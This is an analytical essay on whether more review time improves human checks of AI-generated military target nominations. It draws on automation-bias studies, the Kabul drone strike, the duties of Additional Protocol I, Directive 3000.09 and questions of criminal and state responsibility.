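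Rosbach and colleagues had 28 people trained in pathology estimate the percentage of tumour cells in 20 images, first alone and then, two weeks later, with an AI's estimate in front of them. Half the images had a time limit. The experts abandoned a correct estimate for a wrong one from the AI at a rate of about 7%. The time limit did not make this more frequent, but it made the resulting errors larger. The experts relied on the AI significantly more when time was short, although their own first estimates still influenced their final answers slightly more than the AI's did. More experienced experts relied on the AI less.

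Taking longer can also lead people to reject good advice. *Raising the Stakes* (2025) reports a medical diagnosis experiment in which participants who took longer over a decision were more likely to resist wrong AI advice but less likely to accept correct advice. Each extra unit of decision time, on the study's scale, was associated with roughly triple the odds of resisting wrong advice (an odds ratio of 3.09) and about 40% lower odds of accepting correct advice (0.58). The figures imply that the gain in resistance disappeared in the higher-stakes group, where the odds ratio was about 1. Participants chose how long to take, so the extra time may not have caused these differences. They may have been slower on cases where they already doubted the AI.

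*Offloading Score* (2026) calls the evidence that time pressure makes people rely more on tools "robust". In its experiment, 40 people had either one hour or four to build a web application with any AI tools they liked. The result adds little independent support, because the researchers assumed this effect to test a new measure of reliance. "Robust" may be fair for reliance in general, despite the conflicting results, but it would be too strong for the claim that more time raises the catch rate, which few of these experiments measured well.

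There are also reasons to expect reviewers to catch a smaller share of errors in real targeting than in the laboratory. In the aircraft, drone-strike, face and pathology experiments, people gave their own answer before they saw the machine's, whereas someone reviewing a nomination starts from the machine's answer. Wrong advice was also very common in the aircraft and drone-strike experiments. Kahn and colleagues cite earlier research in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate aids than with aids whose accuracy varied, so a reviewer who sees one error in a hundred recommendations may be less alert than one who sees fifty in a hundred. The cadet study also could not measure what people miss when a machine gives no warning, the kind of error some staff seem to have made with the outdated record at Minab.

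### How many seconds does a driver need?

Some advocates of a minimum review time draw on research about how much warning a driver who hasn't been watching the road needs before taking over from a self-driving car. In *How much time do drivers need to obtain situation awareness?*, Lu, Coster and de Winter (2017) showed 34 people animated clips of a three-lane motorway with four or six other cars. The clips lasted 1, 3, 7, 9, 12 or 20 seconds. Afterwards, participants placed the cars on an overhead map of the road and marked whether each was slower than their own car, faster, or the same speed.

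The benefit of more time depended on what people had to report. Their counts of the cars did not improve significantly after 7 seconds, nor did their reports of the cars' positions after 12. Their judgement of speed was still improving between 12 and 20 seconds, the length of the longest clip, probably because people have to find the cars before they can watch them move.

ARI cites this study, along with a Canadian report on combat identification, to support its proposal that US law should guarantee a human at least five seconds before an autonomous lethal engagement. ARI says people cannot build minimal awareness in less than about three seconds, and that the gains diminish after about seven. The second claim fits the study's results for counting cars but not for speed. Seven seconds is a common figure in this field, and Lu, Happee and de Winter also give it as roughly what visually distracted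 drivers need. The support for three seconds is weaker. In a pilot, seven people pressed a key when they felt ready to take over. Three seconds was the shortest time anyone found sufficient, and 12 seconds was generally enough. The main study had no clip of five seconds, the minimum ARI proposes.

Lu and colleagues reject a general minimum because the time needed depends heavily on how complex the traffic is. They add that their experiment mostly tested perception, since participants did not have to work out which cars were dangerous or do anything about them. Most of the clips were simple, the cars never changed lane or speed, and the participants came from an engineering university, so the study may underestimate how long ordinary drivers need. Other experiments they describe used harder tasks and found longer times. In one, drivers needed at least eight seconds to notice a hidden hazard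 to pedestrians as well as they did when driving normally. Others suggest that a driver may need 20 to 40 seconds to regain full control of the car.

The results apply best to air defence, where an operator also has to understand moving objects on a screen. Even there, they suggest that five seconds is short, because the operator needs to know where an aircraft is heading, and judgements of motion took longest to improve. The results apply poorly to reviewing a building or a suspected militant. Everything a participant needed was in the clip, but a target reviewer may need to know who owns a phone or when someone last checked an address, which they can't learn by looking at the screen for longer.

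### How many wrong approvals could better review prevent?

A simple formula connects these findings to the number of wrong targets that a force approves:

wrong approvals = nominations × error rate × (1 − catch rate)

With 1,000 nominations and a 10% error rate, 100 nominations are wrong. Reviewers would approve 80 of these if they caught 20% of the errors, and 40 if they caught 60%. Both catch rates are hypothetical, since no military has published one.

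The formula also shows that nominating targets faster can cancel out the benefit of better review. If the force uses its new software to produce 2,000 nominations with the same error rate, reviewers who catch 60% of the errors approve 80 wrong nominations, as many as careless reviewers approved from the shorter list.

Extra time can affect only part of the catch rate. A reviewer catches an error if the available evidence can expose it and the reviewer notices. The catch rate is therefore the share of errors that the evidence could expose, multiplied by the share of those that the reviewer finds. Longer reviews can raise the second share, but they leave the first unchanged unless the reviewer uses the time to find more evidence. The figures in this table are also invented:

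| Review of 100 wrong nominations | Errors the evidence could expose | Share of those found | Catch rate | Wrong approvals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original record, normal time | 25% | 80% | 20% | 80 |
| Original record, unlimited time | 25% | 100% | 25% | 75 |
| Original record plus independent evidence | 75% | 80% | 60% | 40 |

In this example, giving reviewers unlimited time with the original record prevents five wrong approvals, and giving them independent evidence prevents 40. A force with different kinds of errors would get different results. If most of its wrong nominations came from software mislabelling clear photographs, reviewers could catch many of them by looking at the same photographs for longer. But if the mistake is in the record, as at Minab, or the check has nothing to do with the error, as when an officer in Gaza listened for a male voice, reviewers will catch almost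 none of the errors, however long they take.

Lu and colleagues cite a 1988 study in which radiologists looked for cancers on X-rays. In a quarter of a second, they found 30% of the subtle cancers and 70% of the obvious ones. With unlimited time, they found 74% and 98%. The detection rate for subtle cancers more than doubled, which is strong evidence that more time helps when the image contains the answer. But the radiologists still missed about a quarter of the subtle cancers, and finding those would have required a better reader or another kind of test.

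A stricter review will usually reject some correct nominations too. Of the 1,000 nominations, 900 are right. Suppose the quick review wrongly rejects 2% of these, or 18, and the thorough one rejects 10%, or 90. Compared with the quick review, the thorough one then prevents 40 wrong approvals but adds 72 mistaken rejections. If the target is a warehouse that will still be there next week, a rejection may only mean that an analyst has to find better evidence, so the thorough review is plainly better. If it is a rocket launcher about to fire on a town, a mistaken rejection could also kill civilians. A force that reports only how many nominations its reviewers reject therefore leaves out what matters, which is how many of those were wrong.

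### Eight hours of surveillance in Kabul

The US drone strike in Kabul on 29 August 2021 is evidence that more time is not enough. Three days earlier, a suicide bomber had killed 13 American service members and about 170 Afghans at the city's airport, and US forces expected another attack. They used several drones to follow a white Toyota Corolla for about eight hours, then fired a missile at it in a residential courtyard. The strike killed ten civilians, seven of them children. The driver, Zemari Ahmadi, worked for an American aid group. No public account suggests that AI recommended the car as a target.

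Eight hours is 28,800 seconds, 1,440 times as long as the check B. described, and several people were watching. But they began by following the wrong car. Intelligence had warned of a white Corolla, which is a very common model in Kabul. Longer surveillance then gave them more innocent behaviour to misread, and Ahmadi's ordinary working day seemed to confirm their suspicion. Reporters for The New York Times later found that he had driven colleagues around and loaded the car with containers of water, which the military apparently took for explosives.

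The Air Force's inspector general, Lieutenant General Sami Said, reviewed the strike and blamed a combination of execution errors, confirmation bias and poor communication. Confirmation bias is the tendency to read new information as support for what one already believes, as some of the Vincennes crew seem to have done. Said also found that the drone video showed a child in the area about two minutes before the launch, though only a viewer looking for a child would have noticed. His recommendations included countering confirmation bias in strike teams, for example by having someone challenge the team's conclusions.

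The Kabul strike isn't a perfect test of whether more review time helps. Following a car is mostly a way of gathering evidence, and the team may have spent only a small part of the eight hours questioning its own conclusion. The people who made the decision also believed that an attack was imminent. A few more minutes spent reviewing the last part of the video might have revealed the child and stopped the strike.

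Those minutes would not have revealed who Ahmadi was, though. The reporters found this out within two weeks by interviewing his relatives and colleagues and examining security camera footage from the aid group's office. The military could hardly have done the same in a day in a city the Taliban had just taken. But it could have compared the addresses on Ahmadi's route with a list of aid organisations in far less than eight hours, and that might have raised a doubt.

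### Is time necessary or sufficient?

Every check takes some time, but the minimum depends on the check, so no single number of seconds can be right for all of them. Hua and colleagues cite an experiment in which people matched faces with about 60% accuracy when they saw them for 0.2 seconds and nearly 90% when they saw them for two seconds. Having no time limit made little further difference. A second or two would also have been enough to read the airliner's altitude on the Vincennes, but finding and studying a recent satellite image might take ten minutes.

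More time is not enough to make human review better. Holbrook's participants had no evidence left to consult, and the Kabul strike team had plenty of video but interpreted it according to a false belief. More time would help most where a reviewer has good evidence available but skips it because other targets are waiting. That may well describe the days before the Minab strike, but not B.'s check in Gaza.

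Researchers can measure what people examine as well as how long they take. Rieger, Heilmann and Manzey (2021), in *Visual search behavior and performance in luggage screening*, hid each X-ray behind a cover that participants had to remove with the mouse, and recorded how much of the image each person uncovered before deciding. A military could log which images and reports a reviewer opened. Without such a log, a 20-minute approval does not show that the officer opened a satellite image, although a 20-second approval is good evidence that the officer did not study one in that time.

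## How much checking does the law of war require?

The law of war sets no minimum review time. It requires the people who plan and decide on attacks to establish certain facts about a target, as far as circumstances allow, so a lawful review lasts as long as that takes.

The main written source is Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Four of its duties bear on anyone who reviews a nomination:

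| Duty | Articles | What the reviewer must do |
|---|---|---|
| Verify | 57(2)(a)(i) | Everything feasible to confirm that the target is military, not civilian |
| Presume | 50(1), 52(3) | In case of doubt, treat a person as a civilian, and a house, school or place of worship as in civilian use |
| Weigh | 51(5)(b), 57(2)(a)(iii) | Refrain if the expected civilian harm would be excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated |
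| Cancel | 57(2)(b) | Call off or suspend the attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military or that the civilian harm would be excessive |

Under Article 52(2), a building is a military objective only if it contributes effectively to military action and destroying it would bring a definite military advantage "in the circumstances ruling at the time". Having once been part of a naval base does not make a building a military objective, so a reviewer can't verify its status from an old record alone.

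The duty to presume, in case of doubt, that a school is not a military target also depends on the duty to verify. The presumption could not protect the school at Minab if the reviewers saw only a record that listed it as a military compound, because they had to learn that it might be a school before they could doubt the record.

The duty to verify targets falls on "those who plan or decide upon an attack", and a staff can divide the work. Article 57 does not specify who must cancel an attack, but the ICRC's 1987 commentary applies that duty mainly to the people carrying it out. A pilot who sees children at the target therefore cannot rely on a commander's earlier approval.

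### Who has to follow these rules

More than 170 states have joined the protocol, including Britain, Germany and Australia. The United States signed it but never ratified it, and Israel never signed. Both accept that they must distinguish civilians from military targets, avoid excessive civilian harm and take feasible precautions under customary law, the rules that states follow because they consider themselves legally obliged to. Staying outside the treaty therefore has less effect on their duties to verify targets, weigh expected civilian harm and cancel attacks than on the presumption of civilian status.

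The Pentagon's *Law of War Manual* used to reject that presumption as a rule of customary law. Since July 2023 it has told commanders to presume that people and objects are protected unless the information available at the time indicates that they are military objectives. This wording is close to the protocol's but may be easier to satisfy. Under the protocol, a person is protected if doubt remains. Under the American wording, an officer could argue that a software nomination is information indicating a military objective, and the dispute would then be about how reliable the information has to be. The United States also counts as military objectives some objects that sustain an enemy's war effort economically, such as oil facilities, a position many other states do not accept.

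In its 2006 judgment on targeted killings, Israel's Supreme Court required thoroughly verified information about a person's identity and activity, placed a heavy burden of proof on the army, and held that in case of doubt "careful verification is needed before an attack is made". The court was considering individual operations against civilians who take a direct part in hostilities, a category in which it included members of armed groups. The government could argue that a full-scale war leaves less time to check each person. Even so, it is hard to see how listening for a male voice could count as careful verification of anyone's identity.

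### What "feasible" means

Several treaties on particular weapons define feasible precautions as those that are "practicable or practically possible", considering all the circumstances at the time, both humanitarian and military. The United States and Israel have accepted this definition in a 1996 protocol on landmines, and many states gave "feasible" the same meaning when they joined Additional Protocol I. The relevant circumstances include the time, staff and sensors available, the danger to the attacker's forces, and the danger to civilians from acting or waiting.

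Lawyers judge these decisions by asking what a reasonable commander would have done with the information available at the time. In the 2003 trial of Stanislav Galić, who had commanded the Bosnian Serb forces besieging Sarajevo, the Yugoslavia war crimes tribunal asked what "a reasonably well-informed person in the circumstances of the actual perpetrator", making reasonable use of that information, could have expected. A commander who honestly believes a target is military may therefore still fail the test if evidence to the contrary was easy to obtain.

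A German case suggests how much checking a court may consider enough. In September 2009, Colonel Georg Klein, who commanded the German base at Kunduz in Afghanistan, ordered American aircraft to bomb two fuel tankers that the Taliban had hijacked. The tankers were stuck in a riverbed, and many of the people around them turned out to be villagers collecting fuel. The bombs killed dozens. Klein had watched aerial video that could not show who the people were, and an informant had repeatedly told his staff by telephone that they were all insurgents. In 2016 the Federal Court of Justice rejected claims for compensation, partly because it found that Klein had taken the practicable reconnaissance steps and could not have recognised that civilians were present.

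Klein took far longer than 20 seconds, but much of the checking was asking the same informant again. Repeated calls could expose inconsistencies in the informant's account, but they were a poor way to find out whether it was wrong. Klein also declined the aircrew's suggestion to fly low over the crowd as a warning, which might have scattered it. The judgment suggests that the legal duty to verify can be met without independent verification.

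The committee advising the tribunal's prosecutor did consider the number of seconds when it reviewed NATO's 1999 bombing of Yugoslavia. A NATO aircraft had fired two guided bombs at a railway bridge in the Grdelica gorge as a passenger train was crossing, killing at least ten people. The committee estimated that the person guiding the bombs probably had less than seven or eight seconds to react, and used that estimate to judge whether the crew could have stopped. It recommended against a criminal investigation, although its members disagreed about whether the crew had been reckless with the second bomb. It did not say whether eight seconds would generally be enough, and neither the protocol nor customary law specifies a number of seconds.

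### Can a 20-second approval be lawful?

Critics of fast approvals argue that a 20-second look doesn't count as verification when reviewers had more time and knew the tool's error rate. If one nomination in ten is wrong, and nothing distinguishes the wrong ones, every nomination carries some doubt. A reviewer who chose not to reduce that doubt when they could have hasn't done "everything feasible". Human Rights Watch's *Addressing Artificial Intelligence in the Military Domain* (2026) warns that protection will gradually weaken if states substitute probabilities for legal assessment. Opinio Juris' *Testing the Limits* (2026) puts the burden on states to show, in a way others can verify, that their use of these tools is lawful.

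Defenders reply that the last approval is only part of the review. Global Security Review's *Why the First AI War Is Still a Human Struggle* (2026) says it is a misunderstanding to think that forces approve strikes in seconds without meaningful review, and argues that people remain central to targeting in the Iran campaign. The law partly supports this argument, because it does not require the commander to repeat the staff's work. The committee on the NATO bombing also wrote that a few mistakes do not necessarily make precautions inadequate if they have worked in a very high percentage of cases. Some lawyers go further and argue that Article 57 requires an analysis but does not require a human to perform it. The ICRC disagrees and maintains that people must decide whether an attack is lawful.

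Suppose an air force plans to bomb a man's home in six hours because software has identified him as a junior militant. The software is known to misidentify 10% of the people it names. An analyst could spend half an hour finding out who really uses the man's phone, and the delay would endanger nobody. If the only human check is a 20-second one that could not expose a mistaken identity, the critics are right, because a useful check was practicable and nobody made it.

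Now suppose a separate team has already confirmed the man's identity from other evidence, and an observer has just seen him go inside. The commander may need only 20 seconds to read their findings and approve the strike, provided the estimate of civilian harm is also sound. A 20-second approval would be much harder to defend if the commander had reason to know that the team was passing names along without checking them.

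The error rate also affects how a commander weighs civilian harm. If the software is right 90% of the time and there is a 70% chance that the man is home when the bomb lands, the chance of hitting a militant is about 63%, assuming the two are independent. His wife and three children may be home either way. A commander who treats the man's identity and presence as certain will overestimate the military advantage and may accept a risk to the family that the real odds don't justify. Dorsey (2025) argues in *The erosion of human(e) judgement in targeting* that attackers must exhaust their duties of care and precaution before and during this weighing. On that view, a low estimate of civilian deaths does not excuse skipping an identity check.

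A harder case is a force with a thousand such houses on its list. Its lawyers could say that 20 seconds each was all that was feasible with the staff available. Military considerations count, and the NATO committee accepted that commanders need some discretion over how they use their resources. But the force also chose how many houses to nominate and how soon to bomb them. If it could postpone the doubtful ones with little military disadvantage, the length of its list is a weak excuse. In Gaza, the targeting centre's reported staff could have spent far longer than 20 seconds on each person Lavender marked. A quick check would be easier to justify for rocket launchers about to fire on a town.

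A short review is easier to defend when a missile is incoming. An air-defence crew may have a minute before it is killed, so a 20-second decision can be lawful even if another five minutes would have resolved any doubt about the target. When Britain joined the protocol, it declared that the presumption of civilian status applies only in cases of substantial doubt and does not override a commander's duty to protect his troops. For operations at sea or in the air, Article 57(4) requires "all reasonable" precautions, a standard the ICRC's commentary considers slightly less demanding than the general rule's "all feasible" precautions. The *Tallinn Manual*, an expert study of the law on cyber warfare, notes that the US Navy's handbook for commanders also uses the "all reasonable" wording.

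Some checks are possible even under a short deadline. It was reasonable to expect someone on the Vincennes to read the airliner's altitude, even in a gun battle. The Patriot crew that fired on the Tornado could have asked a neighbouring battery what it saw, if the radio link allowed. But these precautions exist to protect civilians, so a crew that fires on its own side does not breach them merely by checking too little. Armed forces have to prevent such mistakes mainly through their own rules.

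### What the Red Cross asks for

The ICRC's *Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Artificial Intelligence*, from April 2025, accepts that decision-support systems can help protect civilians, for example by gathering information about their location. But the ICRC is concerned that someone may attack based on the software's output alone and become "a human rubber stamp".

Under the submission's preliminary recommendations, reviewers should cross-check the output against all other reasonably available intelligence and never make it the sole basis for a legal assessment. Developers should let users challenge the output and see how current the underlying data are, which might have helped at Minab. They should also test how people use the software, including whether users trust it too much. After using the tool in combat, armed forces should investigate how it performed and suspend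 it if they find problems that affect its reliability or its compliance with the law.

The ICRC also recommends "tactical patience", which can mean slowing down at certain points to leave time for deliberation, but it doesn't specify a number of seconds. This flexibility makes sense because the checks differ so much, but it also makes the recommendations easy to satisfy formally without much checking. The Israeli military's published procedure already bars using the software as the sole basis for identifying a target, yet it lets the analyst decide whether to look for evidence from other sources.

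The recommendations carry less legal weight than the treaty duties they interpret. The ICRC wants new binding rules on autonomous weapons, but for decision-support systems it starts from existing law and leaves open whether states need further rules, guidance or policy. In March, the ICRC (2026) warned again that bringing AI into targeting could erode existing limits.

### What Directive 3000.09 adds

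US policy, set out in the Department of Defense's Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires designers of autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". The directive does not define "appropriate". According to Just Security, American diplomats said in 2016 that the phrase was deliberately vague because the right level depends on the circumstances.

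The directive is more specific about how the Pentagon should build and approve these weapons. The weapons must undergo realistic testing, and trained operators must be able to understand the controls, see the system's status and switch functions on and off. The weapon must finish an engagement within a time and area consistent with what its commander intended, or else stop or prompt the operator for more input. This is the directive's main condition on timing, and it doesn't guarantee the operator any time to think. People who authorise or use the weapons must act with appropriate care and follow the law of war.

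The directive requires senior officials to approve most autonomous weapons before development and again before use. It exempts several categories, including operator-supervised weapons that defend bases, ships or vehicles against sudden or massed attacks. These may engage only equipment, such as missiles, not people. Exempt weapons don't need the extra approval, but they must still allow human judgment.

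Whether the directive covers decision-support systems depends on what counts as part of a weapon, because it excludes systems "that are not weapon systems". Target-spotting software built into a semi-autonomous missile launcher would be covered, but a separate platform that recommends targets to a headquarters, as Maven does, probably would not. The people who then authorise a strike with a covered weapon still have to take appropriate care. Retired Air Force general David Deptula told Task & Purpose that the critical distinction is between AI that supports the steps leading to a strike and AI that controls them. That distinction helps identify who makes the decision, but the AI would still count as support even if a reviewer approved every nomination unread.

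In June 2026, President Trump ordered the Pentagon to update the directive by early September and review it every year after that. A week after the order, Senator Ruben Gallego asked Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth how the new version would guard against harm from AI-generated targeting recommendations, among other risks, according to DefenseScoop's *Senator questions Pentagon’s plan to revise autonomous weapons policy* (2026). No revised text appears to have been made public by early December, so the 2023 edition is still the latest public version, though the Pentagon may have changed its policy privately. Just Security's *Civilian Protection in the Age of Military AI* (2026) found that the military AI bills before the Senate also don't specify how much time a reviewer needs.

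## Who can be held responsible when the review took seconds?

A force can breach the duty to verify without any of its members committing a crime. To punish someone, a court or disciplinary board needs a particular person, a rule that person broke and, usually, evidence of what they knew. In *Criminal Accountability for AI Generated War Crimes*, Scharf and Bazzy (2026) ask who that person should be when AI leads people into a targeting mistake. Their candidates are programmers, procurement officers, operators, battlefield commanders and the commanders' superiors.

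Suppose that software nominates a teacher as a militant because he bought a second-hand phone that a militant had once used. An intelligence officer approves the nomination in 20 seconds, nobody else checks the teacher's identity, and that night a bomb kills him and his family. The officer's commander had set the number of nominations to clear in each shift, officials had decided how many reviewers to employ, and a company had built the software.

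### The officer who approved the nomination

The Rome Statute, the treaty that created the International Criminal Court, makes it a war crime to intentionally direct an attack against civilians. Article 30 requires intent and knowledge unless another provision sets a different standard. A person knows of a consequence if they are aware it will occur "in the ordinary course of events". Under Article 32, a mistake of fact excludes responsibility if it removes the required mental element. The officer believed the teacher was a militant, so the approval was probably not a crime under the statute, even if the belief was careless.

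The result could change if recklessness were enough. A person is reckless if they knowingly take an unjustified risk, as an officer does when they know the software is wrong about one person in ten and approve its nominations without a useful check. In the Galić case, the Yugoslavia tribunal held that recklessness could be enough for the crime of attacking civilians, but negligence could not.

ICC judges have disagreed about whether recklessness is enough. In 2007 a pre-trial chamber accepted a form of it in the case of Thomas Lubanga, a Congolese militia leader. Another chamber rejected it in 2009 in the case of Jean-Pierre Bemba, a former Congolese vice-president. In 2014 the appeals judges in Lubanga's case required "virtual certainty" that the consequence would follow. Supporters of the lower standard argue that the definition of attacking civilians is one of the exceptions Article 30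 allows. The legal scholar Marta Bo adds that autonomy in targeting changes the conditions in which people form their beliefs, which affects parts of the mental element, according to the Asser Institute's *Autonomous weapons and the responsibility gap in the ICC Statute*. But a 10% chance that the teacher was a civilian is far from virtual certainty, so the ICC would be unlikely to convict the officer under the appeals judges' standard.

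A very short review is mainly evidence of recklessness or negligence. A log of the 20-second review would not be enough to prove intent, and it might help the defence by showing how little the officer knew. The log would be much better evidence of intent if it showed that the officer spent 20 minutes on the file, opened a report that the target's phone had been sold, and approved the strike anyway.

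Military discipline has a lower threshold. Under US military law, a service member is guilty of dereliction if they neglect a duty they knew about or reasonably should have known about, though ineptitude alone is not an offence. If orders required the reviewing officer to do an identity check, a log could show that the officer skipped it. Commanders can also reprimand, retrain or remove people without a trial.

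The force itself decides whether to use these powers. In 2015 a US gunship attacked a Médecins Sans Frontières hospital in Kunduz and killed 42 people. The military took administrative action against 16 of its members and prosecuted none. General Joseph Votel, then head of Central Command, said the term "war crime" was typically reserved for intentional acts. The Pentagon punished nobody for the 2021 drone strike in Kabul.

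### The commander who set the pace

Article 28 of the Rome Statute makes a military commander responsible for crimes by forces under their effective control if the commander knew about the crimes or, in the circumstances, should have known. The prosecutor must also prove that the commander failed to take all necessary and reasonable measures to prevent or punish the crimes, and that the crimes resulted from the commander's failure to control the forces properly.

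Article 28's "should have known" standard is much easier to meet than Article 30's, but Article 28 applies only if a subordinate committed a crime. If the officer made an honest mistake about the teacher, there was no crime for the commander to prevent. Article 28 would therefore not cover a commander who ran a careless process in which everyone sincerely trusted the software.

A prosecutor could instead charge the commander directly under Article 25, which covers someone who commits a crime "through another person", even if that other person is not criminally responsible. The prosecutor would then have to prove the commander's own intent and knowledge, and the number of nominations could help. If 10% of nominations are wrong and the errors are independent, the chance that 100 unchecked names are all correct is less than one in 30,000. The commander could therefore be virtually certain that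 the list included civilians, even though the officer knew only that one man might be a civilian.

The defence would reply that every army knows some of its attacks will hit the wrong people, and that expecting mistakes is different from aiming at civilians. That reply is persuasive for a commander who put reasonable checks in place, but weaker for one who removed them while knowing the error rate. No international court appears to have ruled on this question for AI-generated targets.

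A quota affects blame because it determines what the officer could have done. If a reviewer works eight hours and spends 75% of them reviewing, the shift contains 21,600 seconds of review. The same 20-second approval then looks quite different under two quotas:

| Nominations per shift | Average time available | What the record suggests |
|---|---|---|
| 60 | 6 minutes | The officer had time for a longer check and did not use it |
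| 1,080 | 20 seconds | The commander left no time for a longer check |

Under the higher quota, an officer who spent five minutes finding out who used the teacher's phone would fall 14 nominations behind. The commander knew the rate, had the authority to lower it and could have worked out how much time it allowed. Prosecutors or investigators would still need evidence that the quota was real, such as orders, performance reports or warnings to reviewers who fell behind. If other reviewers also averaged 20 seconds, the commander was probably responsible for the pace, but the officer would have to explain the shorter reviews if the others averaged five minutes.

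The quota would not necessarily excuse the officer. Under Article 33, a person who commits a war crime on orders remains responsible unless they had a legal duty to obey, they did not know the order was unlawful, and the order was not manifestly unlawful. An order to clear 1,080 nominations a shift does not look manifestly unlawful as written. But the officer still chose to approve the nominations if they could have rejected them or marked them "unverified".

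### The officials who fixed the staffing

Article 28 makes it harder to hold civilian superiors responsible than military commanders. A civilian official must have known about the subordinates' crimes or "consciously disregarded information which clearly indicated" them, and the crimes must have concerned activities within the official's effective responsibility and control. Article 28 also requires a crime by a subordinate, so if the officer made an honest mistake, the officials would not be liable either.

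ICC judges used the test for civilian superiors in November 2024, when they issued arrest warrants for Israel's prime minister, Benjamin Netanyahu, and former defence minister, Yoav Gallant. Opinio Juris' *Netanyahu and Gallant ICC Arrest Warrants* (2024) describes the warrants as a possible opportunity for the court to examine AI-supported targeting, with many "ifs". The allegations centre on starvation but also include attacks on civilians. The court has jurisdiction over crimes in Gaza because Palestine is a member. Neither Iran nor the United States has joined, so the court could not try anyone for the Minab strike unless Iran accepted its jurisdiction or the UN Security Council referred the case.

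For most staffing decisions, the realistic forms of accountability are political and administrative, such as legislative hearings, inspector-general inquiries and dismissal. A legislature could calculate how much time officials had allowed for each review by comparing the number of reviewers with the expected number of nominations. An official who approved the staffing after being warned in a planning memo of 20-second reviews could hardly claim to be surprised by them. The Pentagon's cuts to Central Command's civilian-harm team were a staffing decision made by people who did not have to review targets themselves.

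### The developer

Matt Mahmoudi, a researcher at Amnesty International, told +972 Magazine that technology companies working with the Israeli military risked being found guilty of aiding and abetting. The ICC can try people but not companies, so only individual engineers or executives could face charges there. Aiding a crime would be hard to prove against them, because Article 25 requires that the person act "for the purpose of facilitating" the crime, and a supplier may want only to fulfil a contract. A separate rule covers people who intentionally contribute to a group's crime while knowing of the group's criminal intention, but that intention would also be hard to prove if the reviewers believed they were attacking militants.

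Civil claims face other obstacles. Families of people who died on Iran Air Flight 655 sued the US government and companies that had helped build Aegis. In *Koohi v. United States* (1992), a federal appeals court dismissed the case because US law preserves the government's immunity for wartime combat activities. The court extended similar protection to the companies. In *Boyle v. United Technologies* (1988), the Supreme Court had already given military contractors a defence against claims over defective designs. The defence applies if the government approved reasonably precise specifications, the equipment met them, and the contractor warned the government of dangers that only the contractor knew about.

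Review times could matter to that last condition. If the company's own data showed that customers were clearing nominations in seconds, and its engineers knew that the software needed much longer checks, its failure to warn the military could weaken the defence. The immunity for combat activities might still defeat the claim. Palantir's statement that it is not responsible for identifying deficiencies in intelligence may be right about its contract, but it does not address what the company knew about how people were using Maven.

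### The state

A state can be responsible even when no individual is guilty. Under the articles on state responsibility that the UN's International Law Commission adopted in 2001, a state commits a wrong when conduct attributable to it breaches one of its international obligations. Armed forces are organs of the state, so their conduct on duty is attributable to it even when they exceed their orders. The Rome Statute does not affect this responsibility.

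This route fits the teacher's case best. A claimant could argue that the force failed to take feasible precautions, without proving which of its members should have checked the phone. Review-time records would be direct evidence. If the force had enough staff to review every nomination for ten minutes but took 20 seconds, it would struggle to claim that a longer check was impracticable. Lawyers disagree about whether a reasonable mistake excuses a state that hits a civilian, but a mistake is harder to call reasonable if the force skipped an easy check.

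Finding a court is the difficult part. The International Court of Justice can hear a dispute between states only if both have consented to its jurisdiction, and families usually face immunity laws in the courts of the country that attacked them. In the Kunduz fuel tanker case, Germany's Federal Court of Justice held that the country's law on official liability did not cover its army's combat operations abroad. States sometimes pay without accepting liability, as the United States did for Flight 655, which may help families but does not establish who was at fault.

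### Does AI leave a responsibility gap?

Andreas Matthias (2004) coined the term "responsibility gap" in *The Responsibility Gap*. People are normally responsible for a machine because they can control it and predict what it will do. Matthias argued that this isn't true of machines that learn, since both the manufacturer and the operator may be unable to predict their behaviour. Robert Sparrow (2007) applied the idea to war in *Killer Robots*. Sparrow argued that no one can fairly be held responsible for an autonomous weapon's choices, because programmers may have warned about the risks, commanders can't control those choices, and it makes no sense to punish a machine. Since a just war requires someone to be responsible for deaths, Sparrow concluded that using such weapons would be unethical.

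Both wrote about machines that act by themselves, but the software in the teacher's case only made a recommendation. Its individual errors may have been unpredictable, but the officers in Gaza knew Lavender's reported error rate and the kinds of people it wrongly marked. A commander who uses a tool with known faults and removes the checks can be responsible for taking that risk, even without predicting any particular mistake.

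Some argue that ordinary command responsibility leaves no accountability gap. Marcus Schulzke's *Autonomous Weapons and Distributed Responsibility* (2013) argues that responsibility should be shared along the chain of command, including by the commanders who set the conditions for a weapon's use. Zach Campbell, a surveillance researcher at Human Rights Watch, told +972 Magazine that the problem in Gaza was partly how the military used its systems, and that "those are human decisions".

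Soldiers already make fatal mistakes that are not crimes, so the legal scholar Kevin Jon Heller argues that an accountability gap created by autonomous weapons matters only if it is larger than the existing one. Marta Bo replies in *Countering the Humans vs AWS Narrative and the Inevitable Accountability Gaps* (2025) that the existing gap is real but not inevitable. She also argues that the two gaps can't be cleanly compared, partly because armed forces increasingly combine human decisions with AI recommendations.

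The reply based on command responsibility is convincing about morality and military discipline but too optimistic about criminal law. The commander in the teacher's case may deserve blame for the quota, but Article 28 does not apply if the officer committed no crime, and charging the commander directly requires proof of the commander's own intent. Heller is right that this problem existed before AI, although AI can make it bigger by letting a force make many more honest mistakes under one policy.

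Some lawyers have proposed a rebuttable presumption that commanders who authorise high-risk decision-support systems were reckless. The ICC could not adopt this without amending its statute, because Article 67 protects defendants from having to rebut a presumption. *Modes of Liability for AI-Enabled Crimes in International Criminal Law* (Coco, 2026) treats the mental state of people who work with AI as a separate problem from identifying who bears responsibility. The teacher's case supports that distinction, since everyone involved is easy to identify but what they knew and intended is hard to prove.

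### When the nearest person takes the blame

Responsibility can also fall on someone who had little power to prevent the failure. In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Clare Elish compares this person to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a crash to protect the driver. Elish argues that in complex automated systems, the nearest human operator can take the blame, which protects the reputation of the technology and the organisation behind it.

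A self-driving Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Prosecutors found no basis for charging the company, but they charged the safety driver, Rafaela Vasquez. She pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023 and received three years' probation. Federal investigators criticised Uber's safety procedures but also found that Vasquez had been looking at a phone before the crash. The person nearest to an accident can be badly placed to prevent it and still be partly at fault, and Elish's concept provides no test for deciding how much of the fault is theirs.

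The military cases don't fit the crumple-zone pattern well. The Patriot and Vincennes crews escaped formal punishment, so they did not take the legal blame for their superiors. The bigger risk in armed forces may be that having a human reviewer reassures the public before a strike, and the reviewer's honest mistake then protects everyone from blame afterwards.

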